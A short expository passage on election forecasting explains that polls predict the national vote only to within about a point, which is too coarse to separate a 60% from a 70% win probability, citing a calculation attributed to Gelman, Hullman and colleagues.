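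Polls have predicted the national vote to within about a point on average. That is accurate enough for forecasts to distinguish a landslide from a close race, but not a 60% chance of winning from a 70% one. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues calculate that a shift of only about a tenth of a point in the expected vote changes the win probability by one percentage point, and that shift is far smaller than any poll can measure.
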